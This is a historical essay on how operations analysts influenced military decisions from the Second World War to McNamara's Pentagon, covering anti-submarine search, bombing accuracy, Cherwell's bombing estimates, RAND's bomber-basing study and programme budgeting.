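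In the third area aircraft flew far more hours, but the sweep rate was only a third of that in the other two. Crews spent three-quarters of their hours in the zone nearest the coast and less than 1 per cent in the outermost one, where an hour's flying found ten times as many U-boats. Officers had noticed that most sightings came close to the shore, which seemed a good reason to fly there, but they had not had time to work out that nearly all the flying was there too. Going by the raw count of sightings, they might have sent even more aircraft inshore.

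The command moved some of its flying out to sea, though other duties kept many aircraft near the coast. The U-boats farther out then became more careful, and sightings there fell to four or five per thousand hours, about three times the inshore figure. These ratios imply about 1.5 sightings per thousand hours inshore and 15 in the outer zone before the change. Moving 2,000 hours a month, the shift Morse and Kimball considered, would have added about 27 sightings if the U-boats had not reacted, but only about 6 once they had. The advice was still right, but a forecast that ignored the enemy's response would have been more than four times too high.

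Analysts could also tell from the sweep rate when the enemy had changed something. In late summer 1942, the rate in the Bay of Biscay fell to about a fifth of its earlier value because the Germans were fitting U-boats with receivers that detected the aircraft's radar. It recovered in 1943 as the RAF introduced shorter-wavelength radar.

### The Eighth Air Force learns where its bombs fall

American airmen had gone to war expecting to hit individual factories from high altitude in daylight. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, a 1942 air planning paper, called precise bombing from 20,000 to 25,000 feet "perfectly feasible", based on the first operations of one bomber group. It predicted that better-trained groups would do better still.

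Major General Ira Eaker of the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, set up an operations research section in September 1942, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Army Air Forces called this work operations analysis. When the analysts arrived in late October, the Eighth had no system for recording where its bombs fell or calculating its accuracy, as The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force* recounts from Charles McArthur's history of the section. The analysts created one using cameras that took photographs automatically during bombing runs.

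The analysts' best-known contribution concerned who should decide when to drop the bombs. Each bomber followed a leader for direction, but its own bombardier judged when to release. Late in 1942 Colonel Curtis LeMay devised a tighter formation to defend against German fighters. Bombardiers could no longer judge the release individually in this formation, so he proposed that every aircraft drop its bombs when the leader did. The analysts had independently suspected that this would be more accurate. It contradicted normal practice, and many officers doubted it, but the analysts could now compare missions flown LeMay's way with others. LeMay already had the idea and the authority to try it with his own crews. The analysts' evidence convinced people outside his command and made it the Eighth's standard method.

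The analysts investigated losses as well as accuracy. Crews who had survived being shot down told them that German fighters picked off stragglers. Most stragglers had fallen behind because anti-aircraft fire had damaged an engine, so the analysts recommended armour around the engines to reduce losses to fighters. To get their findings to the crews, they recruited a newspaperman, who produced a monthly magazine with cartoons about gunnery and German tactics.

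McArthur, a former Eighth Air Force bombardier, writes in *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* that less than 15 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point in October 1942 and more than 60 per cent in October 1944. At the later rate, the Eighth needed less than a quarter as many bombs to land the same number inside that circle.

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a lower figure for October 1944, 41.5 per cent, and that covers only bombs that crews aimed by eye. When cloud forced crews to rely on radio or radar, 5 per cent of the bombs fell within the circle. If crews dropped half of a month's bombs through cloud, the overall share would have been about 23 per cent. The weather over Germany was usually bad, so the 60 per cent figure probably exaggerates what the bombers achieved in an ordinary month.

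It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from analysis. Air Force Magazine (2008) puts the share for 1943 at 16 per cent, hardly better than in October 1942, even though LeMay introduced his method late that year. So most of the improvement seems to have come in 1944, when crews had more practice and German fighters were weaker. The analysts' measurements at least let the Eighth see which of its groups bombed most accurately and what they did differently.

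Other air commands wanted analysts too. By October 1943, only a year after Eaker introduced this form of analysis, the Army was planning for it routinely. The War Department's *Tables of organization and equipment. 1-787S. Army Air Forces* (1943) included a standard staffing table for an operations analysis section.

### Why the coastal convoys were late

Five U-boats began sinking ships off the American east coast on 12 January 1942, according to an abstract of Frank Blazich's study of the Civil Air Patrol in Paperless Archives' *World War II US Anti German U-Boat Warfare Academic Research Reports Download*. The Navy didn't start coastal convoys until mid-May, and Walton dates their full adoption to June. This delay was shorter than Coastal Command's wait for its shallow depth-charge fuse, but convoys required no new invention.

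The Navy knew about British practice. Baker's letter, written two months into the sinkings, acknowledged how much the Navy had learned from British reports. American scientists had also warned the Navy. According to Walton, a committee under the National Academy of Sciences, set up before the United States entered the war, criticised the Navy's research on submarines and called for attention to tactics, training and operational records.

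The Navy waited mainly because it had too few escorts. When the convoys started, it had to take ships from the ocean routes, and the British and Canadian navies lent others. The Army contributed bombers with crews trained for anti-submarine work.

Historians disagree about how much of the delay the shortage explains. Blazich stresses that the Navy's anti-submarine resources were extremely limited when the war began. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic* finds that the Navy's leaders were also ill-prepared, and that the Navy, the Army's air arm and the Coast Guard did not coordinate well enough between January 1942 and April 1943. Walton also emphasises how far the Germans exploited American unreadiness.

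Search theory suggests that the shortage of escorts was a weaker reason for delaying convoys than it sounds. Suppose a U-boat can see a merchant ship from 15 miles away, and 40 ships cross its area. If they sail separately, it has 40 chances to find a target, and each time it will see any ship that passes through a strip of sea 30 miles wide. If they sail together in a convoy five miles across, the strip widens to 35 miles, but the U-boat has only one chance. On average, it would have to sink about 34 ships each time it met the convoy to match the damage from sinking every lone ship it met. No single U-boat was likely to manage that, even against a convoy with hardly any escorts. The advantage of convoys would have been smaller if one boat could call in several others, and convoys also delay ships in port. Even so, the Navy could probably have reduced its losses by starting convoys before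 May, even with weak escorts.

It is less clear that King should have moved escorts from the ocean routes sooner. Those escorts were already protecting other ships, and in August the U-boats went back to attacking convoys in the mid-Atlantic. British experience showed that convoys worked, but not which ocean convoys could best spare their escorts. Somebody had to work that out from American figures, and in January 1942 the Navy had assigned nobody to do it. Morse's group started in April and reached the New York headquarters only in June, when the coastal convoys were already sailing.

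## Where wartime analysis met cabinet decisions

The Admiralty could enlarge its own convoys, and Coastal Command needed only the navy's help to reset its depth charges. Other findings raised questions only the War Cabinet could settle, such as how many fighters to send to an ally. Some of these findings threatened the strategic bombing offensive, which was the RAF's main argument for being a separate service. Analysts found it much harder to get their advice accepted on these questions, and in one important case the advice that was accepted was wrong.

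### Dowding's graph

On 14 May 1940, four days after Germany attacked in the west, the French prime minister Paul Reynaud asked Britain for ten more fighter squadrons. Dowding, still head of Fighter Command, thought that sending them would ruin Britain's own defences. Larnder, who then ran the scientific section at Dowding's headquarters, later recalled that Dowding asked the section for help about two hours before he had to leave for a cabinet meeting. E. C. Williams (not the Williams who worked on depth charges) used the daily losses and the replacement rate to draw graphs of how fast the command was shrinking, and how much faster it would shrink if losses doubled.

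A force of S aircraft that loses L a day and receives R new ones lasts S / (L − R) days. As an illustration, a force of 500 Hurricanes that loses 25 a day and receives 5 lasts 25 days. If losses double to 50 a day and deliveries stay the same, it lasts only 11 days.

The Cabinet kept sending fighters to France after 15 May, the day when, in the popular story, Dowding laid his graph in front of Churchill and persuaded it to stop. It did refuse Reynaud the ten squadrons that day, according to HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defence. On 16 May, however, it agreed to send eight half-squadrons, and Churchill then flew to Paris and asked for six more squadrons. Sir Cyril Newall, the Chief of the Air Staff, told ministers that the bases in northern France had room for only three, according to the official RAF history on ibiblio. The Cabinet therefore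 kept six squadrons in Kent, and three flew to France each morning and three each afternoon. Within about a day of refusing Reynaud, it had arranged to put the equivalent of ten squadrons into the battle.

Churchill ruled out further transfers on 19 May, and the Cabinet confirmed this the next day. By then the Germans had reached the Somme and were threatening or occupying many of the airfields.

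Historians also disagree about what Dowding said on 15 May. The official history says he warned that Hurricanes would soon run out at the current rate of loss, but its account of the meeting doesn't mention a graph. The journalist Cosgrave (1972) wrote that Dowding spoke only once, about bombers, and made his plea about fighters at a cabinet meeting in June. Dowding changed his mind on 16 May. In his introduction to Dowding's own account of the battle, *Battle of Britain Despatch* (Dowding and Cox), Sebastian Cox says the minutes show that Newall did most of the talking, and doubts that Dowding could have won without Newall. Cox's version is the most convincing, because ministers would normally listen to the head of the service before one of his commanders, and the reversal on 16 May is hard to explain if the graph had settled the matter.

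Dowding's next step, his "No more fighters to France" letter (1940), probably had more effect. Writing on 16 May, he asked the Air Ministry to fix the smallest number of squadrons that could defend Britain and to send no more abroad once it reached that number. He had the equivalent of 36 or 37 squadrons, against an agreed minimum of about 52. The Air Staff and Churchill considered the letter, and Churchill's ruling came three days after it was written. But Dowding had first warned the ministry in July 1939 about sending fighters to France.

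The graph showed the losses that sending fighters would bring, but not what it might gain. As Cox points out, if more squadrons could have held the French front, sending them would also have been the best way to defend Britain, because it would have kept German bombers from using French airfields. *The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France* argues that the RAF had a chance to slow the Germans in the Ardennes in the first days, but was reluctant to commit enough fighters. By 15 May that chance had probably gone. The RAF lost 195 Hurricanes in ten days of fighting in northern France, about a quarter of Britain's modern fighters. Newall had to judge whether France was already lost, and he could not do that from the Hurricane graph.

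### The Butt Report

At the same meeting on 15 May, the Cabinet let Bomber Command attack industry in the Ruhr. That night 78 crews set out for oil plants, and only 24 claimed to have found them. Bomber Command kept judging its raids mainly by what crews reported, and for over a year no outsider checked those reports systematically.

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and old friend of Churchill's who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, had the crews' reports checked. He ran a small statistical section for the prime minister. One of his assistants, the economist David Bensusan-Butt, compared the reports with photographs the aircraft had taken as they bombed. According to War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids*, he covered more than 100 raids and over 500 sorties from June and July 1941.

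In August he reported that only a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two-thirds over the French ports, a quarter over Germany and a tenth over the Ruhr. It was two-fifths under a full moon and one-fifteenth under a new moon. About a third of the aircraft that set out did not claim to have attacked, so only about one in five of those sent out got within five miles. A five-mile radius was a generous test, since it covers 79 square miles and a bomb could easily fall within it and still land in a field.

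Senior RAF officers called Butt's statistics faulty and had another report written, according to Fandom's *Butt Report*. They had some grounds, because few aircraft carried cameras and the data covered only two months of raids. But squadrons tended to give the cameras to their better crews, so the true figures would be worse than the reported ones. Post-war studies supported Butt, finding that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

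The Air Staff responded by proposing to destroy 43 German towns with 4,000 bombers, many times the number it had. Churchill replied that it was very disputable whether bombing alone could decide the war. But the ministry did act on Butt's finding. Bomber Command got its research section a month after the report, and in March 1942 it began using Gee, a radio aid that let crews fix their position up to about 300 miles away. Engineers had started work on Gee well before the report, but the report made it harder to deny that crews needed it.

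In February 1942, six months after Butt reported, the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Crews who couldn't find a factory could often find the city around it. The RAF had accepted that its bombers were missing their targets and had chosen ones they could hit. Some people outside the RAF concluded instead that Britain should build fewer bombers, which Butt's figures supported just as well.

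### Cherwell's arithmetic

According to Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*, Cherwell wrote his minute to Churchill on 30 March 1942, during an argument over whether to shrink the bomber force to benefit the army and navy. He assumed that a bomber would make about 14 sorties before it was lost and carry three tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in its lifetime. British experience of German raids suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected British factories to turn out 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If only half of their combined 400,000 tons landed on built-up areas, 20 to 40 million people would become homeless. Cherwell concluded that most of the 22 million people in Germany's 58 largest towns would lose their homes, and he had little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people.

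Tizard did not object to bombing Germany as such, but he thought the factories would deliver at most 7,000 bombers and that only a quarter of their bombs would land where intended. On those assumptions, 50,000 tons would fall on built-up areas instead of 200,000. At Cherwell's own rate of people made homeless per ton, that would leave 5 to 10 million homeless, which would be a disaster for Germany but would not necessarily end the war. Tizard (1942), in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, added that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943.

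The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in *Science and Government* (1961). He described a plan to bomb working-class houses because middle-class ones stood too far apart (passage quoted by justquotes), though Cherwell's minute refers only to built-up areas. Snow wrote that Tizard thought the estimate of houses destroyed was five times too high, and that Blackett independently concluded it was six times too high. Blackett thought Cherwell's main mistake was to assume that every bomber delivered during the period would also drop all the bombs of its working life before the period ended. A bomber that left the factory in the last month would have flown hardly any of its expected 14 sorties by then.

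None of these corrections addressed the weakest step in Cherwell's argument, the inference that destroying houses would break morale. Cherwell cited signs of strain in Hull, and he used figures from a government study of Hull and Birmingham before it was finished. The scientists conducting the study, among them the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, completed their report in April 1942 and found no breakdown of morale in either city.

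He told Tizard that he had meant only a rough estimate. He added that the damage would be catastrophic even if Tizard was right, and the bombing went ahead.

### Why Cherwell prevailed

Cherwell could reach the prime minister at any time. The Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), which catalogued his papers, says he sent his section's work to Churchill as personal minutes, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign. Tizard sent his objections to Cherwell. Churchill had relied on Cherwell for some twenty years and had no time to check assumptions about sorties per bomber. An AI system with good estimates would still be in Tizard's position if those estimates reached ministers only through an adviser who disagreed with them.

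The Air Staff's own figures also agreed with Cherwell's. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared them with an estimate by the senior airman Arthur Tedder, found only slight differences, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough for decisive damage. This would have looked to a minister like independent confirmation, but it was weaker than that if the estimates shared the same assumptions about how many bombs would hit.

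Cherwell was also defending an existing policy, since the Air Ministry had issued its directive six weeks before his minute. To overturn it, Tizard and Blackett needed the Cabinet to give up its only means of attacking Germany directly, when Britain had no army on the Continent and the Soviet Union was demanding help. The Cabinet did ask a judge, John Singleton, for a second opinion. He reported in May that bombing could not be relied on to win the war by itself, but his report changed little.

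Snow wrote that the post-war surveys showed Cherwell's estimate to be ten times too high. In 1942 and 1943 combined, Bomber Command dropped about 200,000 tons of bombs, half of what Cherwell had expected the new bombers to carry, so Tizard was right about the timetable. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that 7.5 million Germans were made homeless during the whole war.

A rough check gives a smaller error. Cherwell's figures imply that each ton of bombs carried would make 50 to 100 people homeless. Bomber Command aimed about 430,000 tons at German towns during the war, or one ton for every 17 people made homeless, which is between a third and a sixth of his figure. Those 17 include people made homeless by American bombs, so the real error was larger. It was large enough to vindicate the critics. German workers also kept working despite the bombing, and arms production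 rose until the summer of 1944.

The airmen had a better case than these figures suggest. Cherwell's numbers were wrong, but that doesn't mean the bombers would have achieved more elsewhere, except perhaps at sea. The raids made Germany keep fighters and thousands of heavy guns at home when it needed them on other fronts. After the firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943, the armaments minister Albert Speer warned Hitler that six more attacks like it could stop arms production. Bomber Command couldn't repeat the attack often enough to test his prediction.

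### What Bomber Command did with its own scientists

Bomber Command took plenty of advice about how to bomb. The Air Ministry records that the command's research section studied radio aids, evasive action and the risk of collision. In May 1942, the section's calculation that collisions would be rare helped persuade the command to send about a thousand aircraft over Cologne in 90 minutes, which overwhelmed the defences. The command was less likely to accept advice that reflected badly on its methods.

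Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, joined the section in 1943, aged 19, to study bomber losses. In an interview with Web of Stories, he said that people of Blackett's calibre never got in, and that the command's secrecy was "mostly against people like Blackett rather than against the Germans". He also blamed the section's head, who in his view told the commander-in-chief only what he wanted to hear.

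Dyson often told the story of the Lancaster's escape hatch. About 50 per cent of the men in American bombers shot down by day survived, compared with 25 per cent in the older British bombers and the Halifax, and 15 per cent in Lancasters. His colleague Mike O'Loughlin traced the difference to the Lancaster's hatch, which was two inches narrower than the Halifax's, and spent two years pressing for a wider one. It arrived when the war was nearly over. If the hatch explained the whole difference between 15 and 25 per cent, widening it would have saved about 700 men for every thousand Lancasters lost, given a crew of seven. Widening a hatch did not require anyone to give up a strategy or a budget, so this delay is harder to excuse than the Cabinet's treatment of Tizard.

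The command told crews that their chances of survival improved with experience. This had been true early in the war, but Dyson found that by 1944 experienced crews were dying at the same rate as new ones. If a bomber had a 4 per cent chance of being lost on each raid, a crew had only a 29 per cent chance of completing the usual tour of 30. The command still told crews that experience helped. The finding should also have been a clue that something even good crews couldn't see was killing them. German night fighters were attacking from below with guns that pointed upwards, but the section failed to work this out in time.

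Some of Dyson's colleagues also wanted to remove the gun turrets, which rarely saved a bomber. The lighter aircraft would have been faster and put fewer men at risk. The command neither adopted the proposal nor tested it. Dyson gave these accounts decades later and with some bitterness, and a commander might reasonably have worried about how flying unarmed bombers would affect morale. But a trial with a few squadrons flying without turrets for a month or two would have settled much of the argument.

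### Bombers for the Atlantic

The navy wanted some of the same aircraft. U-boats did much of their damage in mid-Atlantic, beyond the reach of most land-based aircraft, but the Liberator, an American heavy bomber, could get there with extra fuel tanks. Blackett calculated that a Liberator escorting convoys from Iceland would save at least half a dozen merchant ships in a service life of some thirty sorties. If it bombed Berlin instead, he calculated, it would drop less than 100 tons of bombs, destroy some houses and kill perhaps two dozen people.

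By this estimate, forty Liberators would have saved 240 ships, and Bomber Command would have dropped at most 4,000 fewer tons of bombs, or 1 per cent of the load in Cherwell's minute. The fortieth aircraft would have saved fewer ships than the first, because the first would have gone to the convoys in most danger. But even if the estimate was several times too high, the Atlantic would still have been the better place for a few dozen aircraft.

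Early in 1943 Blackett and E. J. Williams made a more ambitious proposal. They calculated that about 190 more heavy bombers could make the Bay of Biscay extremely dangerous for U-boats, most of which had to cross it to reach the Atlantic. Slessor opposed this recommendation, dismissing the idea of forecasting a battle "by doing sums". He ran Coastal Command, which would have gained the aircraft, so he can't have been protecting his own force.

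Slessor had good reasons to doubt the sums. How many U-boats aircraft found in the Bay depended heavily on radar and on how the Germans responded to it. A forecast from past sightings would have missed the fall in the sweep rate there in 1942. Bombers taken from raids on Germany also lacked the right radar, and their crews had no training in hunting submarines. Slessor wanted fewer, better-equipped aircraft. But his objection applied to exact predictions, and the analysts didn't need one to show that 40 Liberators were worth more at sea than over Berlin. McCue, who has written a book about the Bay campaign, finds that the analysts' predictions there turned out more right than wrong.

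The head of Bomber Command, Sir Arthur Harris, argued for beating the U-boats by destroying the yards and factories that built them, and he regarded patrols over the sea as a defensive waste of bombers. Analysts could examine this claim, and Blackett's statistics and some experimental raids showed that bombing the concrete U-boat shelters in occupied France was almost useless. The Allies still bombed the French ports heavily in early 1943, and destroyed much of the towns without damaging the shelters.

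Fewer than twenty of the long-range Liberators were covering the Atlantic convoys in February 1943. There were several dozen by May, when the U-boats withdrew. The services had been quarrelling over heavy bombers since early 1942, so the change took about a year, during which the Allies suffered some of their worst shipping losses of the war. McCue concludes that Blackett's analyses failed to win support amid rivalries between and within the services, and that something like the right allocation came only because the United States insisted on how its own aircraft should be used.

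### Railways or oil

In the spring of 1944 the Allies had to decide what their heavy bombers should attack before the landings in Normandy, and able analysts disagreed. Zuckerman was by then scientific adviser to Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the invasion's air forces. He had spent the early war studying what explosions do to people, and *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 2017) notes that several years passed before the air force asked for his views on bombing policy. After surveying the results of bombing in Sicily and southern Italy, he proposed wrecking more than 70 railway centres in France and Belgium, including their repair shops and locomotives, to slow German reinforcements heading for Normandy.

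General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Europe, preferred to bomb oil targets. His plan drew on the work of economists at the American embassy in London. They reasoned that German military traffic used only a fraction of the French railways' capacity, so bombers would have to destroy most of the system before the army noticed. Germany had much less spare capacity in oil and depended on a small number of synthetic fuel plants and refineries. The planners expected attacks on these to halve its petrol supply within six months.

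The two plans produced results at different times. On 25 March Spaatz's side conceded that attacks on oil would have little effect before the landings, then planned for about the start of June. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, chose the railways. He said the transport plan was worth adopting if it reduced German movement even somewhat, because no other proposal would help his troops get ashore. The decision was sound even if the economists were right about the railways, because he needed a small benefit in June more than a large one in September.

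The Cabinet then held back part of the plan, because early estimates suggested that it could kill or injure tens of thousands of French and Belgian civilians. Cherwell also opposed the plan. Churchill wanted to keep civilian deaths below 10,000 and appealed to President Roosevelt, who refused on 11 May to restrict the commanders. Raids on many of the railway centres continued in the meantime, but final political clearance came almost seven weeks after Eisenhower chose the plan and less than four weeks before the landings.

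Both sides' forecasts proved partly wrong. Zuckerman had argued from Italian experience that destroying bridges from the air took more effort than it was worth. On 7 May a few American fighter-bombers brought down a bridge over the Seine at Vernon, and by the time of the landings the air forces had cut nearly all the bridges on the lower Seine. By early June French rail traffic had fallen to less than half its January level, though historians still argue over how much of the fall was due to the attacks on railway centres and how much to those on bridges.

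Eisenhower also let Spaatz try his oil plan, starting on 12 May. Germany's synthetic plants made 175,000 tons of aviation fuel in April, 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Output fell much faster than Spaatz's planners had promised.

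## From RAND to McNamara's Pentagon

Spaatz could see within two months how much fuel Germany had lost to his raids. Analysts of future forces had no such feedback, and senior officers used war games as a substitute. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) criticised games in which a Soviet attack devastated the United States but American bombers still struck back. Officers found these results reassuring, but the organisers had usually decided in advance how much warning the bombers would get, so nobody playing the Soviet side could try to approach undetected.

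A weapon's purpose could also change before it flew. Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, gave the example of the B-36 bomber. American planners conceived it in April 1941 to reach Germany from across the Atlantic if Britain fell. By 1943 Britain was safe, and the B-36 became insurance against failing to capture island bases near Japan, and then against trouble with the B-29. After the war it was insurance against allies refusing to provide bases. Then the atomic bomb made a few very long flights worth their cost, which they hardly were with ordinary explosives. In 1941 nobody could have calculated the best design for a job the aircraft acquired in 1945.

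Advice about future forces also affected the services' budgets. A study that recommended submarines over bombers could shift billions of dollars from the Air Force to the Navy, whereas Coastal Command had lost nothing by resetting a fuse.

### The bomber study the Air Force rejected

The mathematician Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, a study of which bomber should carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union, and finished it in 1950. His team compared a huge number of combinations of aircraft and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage for a given cost. They favoured many cheap, slow turboprop aircraft, but the Air Force wanted fast jets.

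Officers objected that the calculation put no value on the lives of the crews. Suppose that $300 million buys either 100 fast bombers or 300 slow ones, and that the defences shoot down 10 per cent of the fast bombers and 40 per cent of the slow ones. Then 90 fast bombers or 180 slow ones get through, so the slow force gets twice as many through for the same money, but it loses 120 crews instead of 10. No air force could have asked its men to accept such losses, and the Air Force went ahead with the jet-powered B-52. Its generals liked fast jets anyway, but they were also right that RAND had maximised the wrong quantity.

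The Air Force made the same kind of mistake. According to Wohlstetter, it told the contractors who planned its American bases to put everything as close together as fire safety allowed, to save on roads and plumbing. A base that met this goal perfectly would be an ideal target. RAND later estimated that one medium-sized atomic bomb would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on most bases.

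### Where to keep the bombers

In May 1951 Hitch asked Albert Wohlstetter to look into an Air Force question about where Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, should have its overseas bases. Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had recently managed a maker of prefabricated houses, at first thought this was a routine logistics problem. Working with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the engineer Robert Lutz, he instead asked which system of bases would let SAC destroy the most targets for its money if the Soviet Union was attacking the bases at the same time.

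Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, started from the Air Force's plan for 1956. SAC would have about 1,600 B-47s, medium bombers that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet industry was between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. SAC therefore planned to keep most of the B-47s at home in peacetime and fly them to a network of about 70 overseas bases when war broke out. The bombers would stay there for several days before their first strike, but bases that close to the Soviet Union were within range of Soviet attack.

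The team compared four ways of basing the same bombers.

| System | Main expense | Risk of losing bombers on the ground | Cost of destroying the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating bases near the Soviet Union | Supplies, defences and lost bombers | Very high | Moderate if the Soviets use 30 bombs against SAC, but as high as with air refuelling if they use 120 |
| Operating bases overseas but farther back | All of these, plus tankers | Almost as high | The highest of the four |
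| American bases, with refuelling in the air | Tanker aircraft | Low, given enough warning | About 3.2 times the cost with ground refuelling |
| American bases, with refuelling stops overseas | Extra airfields and fuel stores | Low, given enough warning | The lowest |

Extending a bomber's range with tankers was expensive because each additional tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 force that used tankers to reach 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one that flew its normal distance, and one that reached 5,200 nautical miles cost ten times as much. Adding a refuelling base raised the three-year cost of a B-47 wing by only about 15 per cent, not counting defences. A bomber would spend just two or three hours on the ground at such a base near enemy territory.

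The Air Force could instead have defended its overseas operating bases better. The team calculated that stronger defences would raise the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent. Both figures can be true only if the defences double the share of bombers that survive an attack. For example, if a bomber costs 100 and half survive, each survivor costs 200. If a bomber costs 130 and all survive, each survivor costs 130, which is 35 per cent less. But the Soviets could cancel this gain by building more or bigger bombs, which would not help them destroy bombers that had already left.

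The bombers were in danger at home too. Eighteen of the 30 American bases were near a coast or the Canadian border and would have less than two hours' warning. An attack that used 120 bombs against SAC might destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if the warning came too late, but less than 20 per cent if they had time to get away. So the team also wanted more radar and faster evacuation.

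The team chose assumptions that favoured the losing systems wherever it could. For example, it let them hold some bombers back to save on tankers and bases. Air Force doctrine was to send nearly all of them, which would have made the losing systems look even worse. Such choices made it hard for an officer who disliked the result to overturn it by disputing one assumption. Most of the calculations covered only attacks on industry, and the team admitted that bases near the front would be better for bombing an advancing army.

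### From briefing to order

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952. RAND issued a summary on 1 March 1953, and the team briefed the Air Staff and the commands about ninety times, by the usual count. Many officers resisted at first, and Congress had already provided $3.5 billion in a single year for bases under the existing plan. An Air Staff committee reported on the study on 1 September, and by the end of 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion. Its plans began to change early in 1954. In the full report, published that April, the team called the old plan the "formerly programmed system".

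The Air Force took about ten months from the summary to revise its war plans, slightly less than Coastal Command needed to get its shallow fuse. That is quick for a decision about a whole nuclear force, but the revised plans covered only some of the B-47 wings. The Air Force was slower to act on the advice about warning and evacuation, which concerned what crews and radar operators did every day. In September 1956, more than two years after the full report, RAND found that the radar network still had large gaps and that SAC still reacted too slowly to get its bombers away.

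The main recommendation was easy to accept because the Air Force gave up very little. It would have somewhat fewer tankers, but it could keep roughly the number of bombers it had planned and use the overseas sites it had already negotiated for. No money went to the Army or Navy. RAND also kept its criticism private. Alain Enthoven, an economist who worked there from 1956 to 1960, said in an interview for American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right* that the Air Force gave RAND's analysts great freedom, but they did not talk to the press or the other services. Larnder had followed much the same rule at Coastal Command.

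The advice was also good for only a limited time. In February 1954, before the full report was out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that a modest number of Soviet intercontinental missiles could defeat SAC even if the Air Force did everything they had recommended. The bases would have at most three minutes' warning, which "would barely permit even prayer". By 1956 RAND was proposing about fifty further measures, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defences. One was for bombers to take off on an uncertain warning and turn back unless they received an order to attack. The Air Force adopted many of these measures, some only after years. The work also led the engineer Paul Weidlinger to design an underground missile silo that could withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers had previously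 thought the limit was 30 or 40.

### Programme budgeting

McNamara came to the Pentagon in January 1961 from the presidency of the Ford Motor Company. A 1958 law had given the Secretary of Defense much more power over the services, and he intended to use it. He made Hitch his comptroller, in charge of the budget, and Enthoven worked under Hitch. RAND's analysts, who had until then advised one service in confidence, now advised the man who decided how much money each service got.

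According to *Civilian Control*, a history of how McNamara ran the department, each service had previously received its budget a year at a time, divided into inputs such as personnel and logistics. Hitch's system, programme budgeting, instead grouped spending by mission and projected it over five years. The Navy's Polaris submarines appeared beside the Air Force's bombers and missiles because all existed to deter or fight a nuclear war. Hitch applied the system to the budget for 1963, which McNamara presented in the spring of 1962, so reforming the largest budget in the government took little more than a year.

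The five-year figures made it harder to start a programme without revealing what it would cost. Enthoven said that the services would tell Congress a weapon would cost $1 billion when they knew it would cost $10 billion. His staff made its own estimates because a weapon worth buying at $5 billion might be a very bad one at $40 billion. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense, pointed out that a 1956 law already required five-year estimates for new programmes across the government, but he described it as a dead letter in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967). McNamara could enforce the same requirement because he could refuse funding.

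McNamara explained his choices in Draft Presidential Memoranda, each of which covered one kind of force, such as nuclear weapons or transport. Enthoven's staff usually wrote the first draft, comparing several force sizes by cost and effect. The services and their heads, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent in objections. McNamara then decided, and the numbers he chose went into the five-year programme. He later said that overruling the Chiefs, even when they were unanimous, "didn't bother me in the slightest". Writing the first draft gave the analysts great influence, since the Chiefs were now commenting on somebody else's proposal. In 1965 McNamara made Systems Analysis a separate office and Enthoven an assistant secretary.

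### Where the curve goes flat

The office typically asked how much one more unit of a weapon would add. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith illustrated this in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) with estimates of what American nuclear warheads would do to the Soviet Union. The first three columns below give their figures for one-megaton warheads that reach their targets, and the last two give the gain from each additional hundred warheads.

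| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Industry destroyed | Added deaths per 100 more warheads (millions) | Added industry per 100 more warheads (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 59% | | |
| 200 | 52 | 72% | 15 | 13 |
| 400 | 74 | 76% | 11 | 2 |
| 800 | 96 | 77% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 77% | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 77% | 1.8 | 0 |

McNamara wanted the Soviet leaders to know that the United States could absorb an attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of their people and destroy half of their industry. Two hundred warheads would be enough. Doubling from 400 warheads to 800 would destroy only one more percentage point of Soviet industry, because the first 400 would already have hit almost every city worth targeting.

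The force had to be larger than this, because some weapons would not survive the first attack and others would fail. If half survive and 80 per cent of those get through, 400 delivered warheads require 1,000 in the force. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, in addition to 656 missiles on Polaris submarines and several hundred bombers. So the calculation gave him an answer when the Air Force asked for more, but it did not limit the United States to the smallest adequate force.

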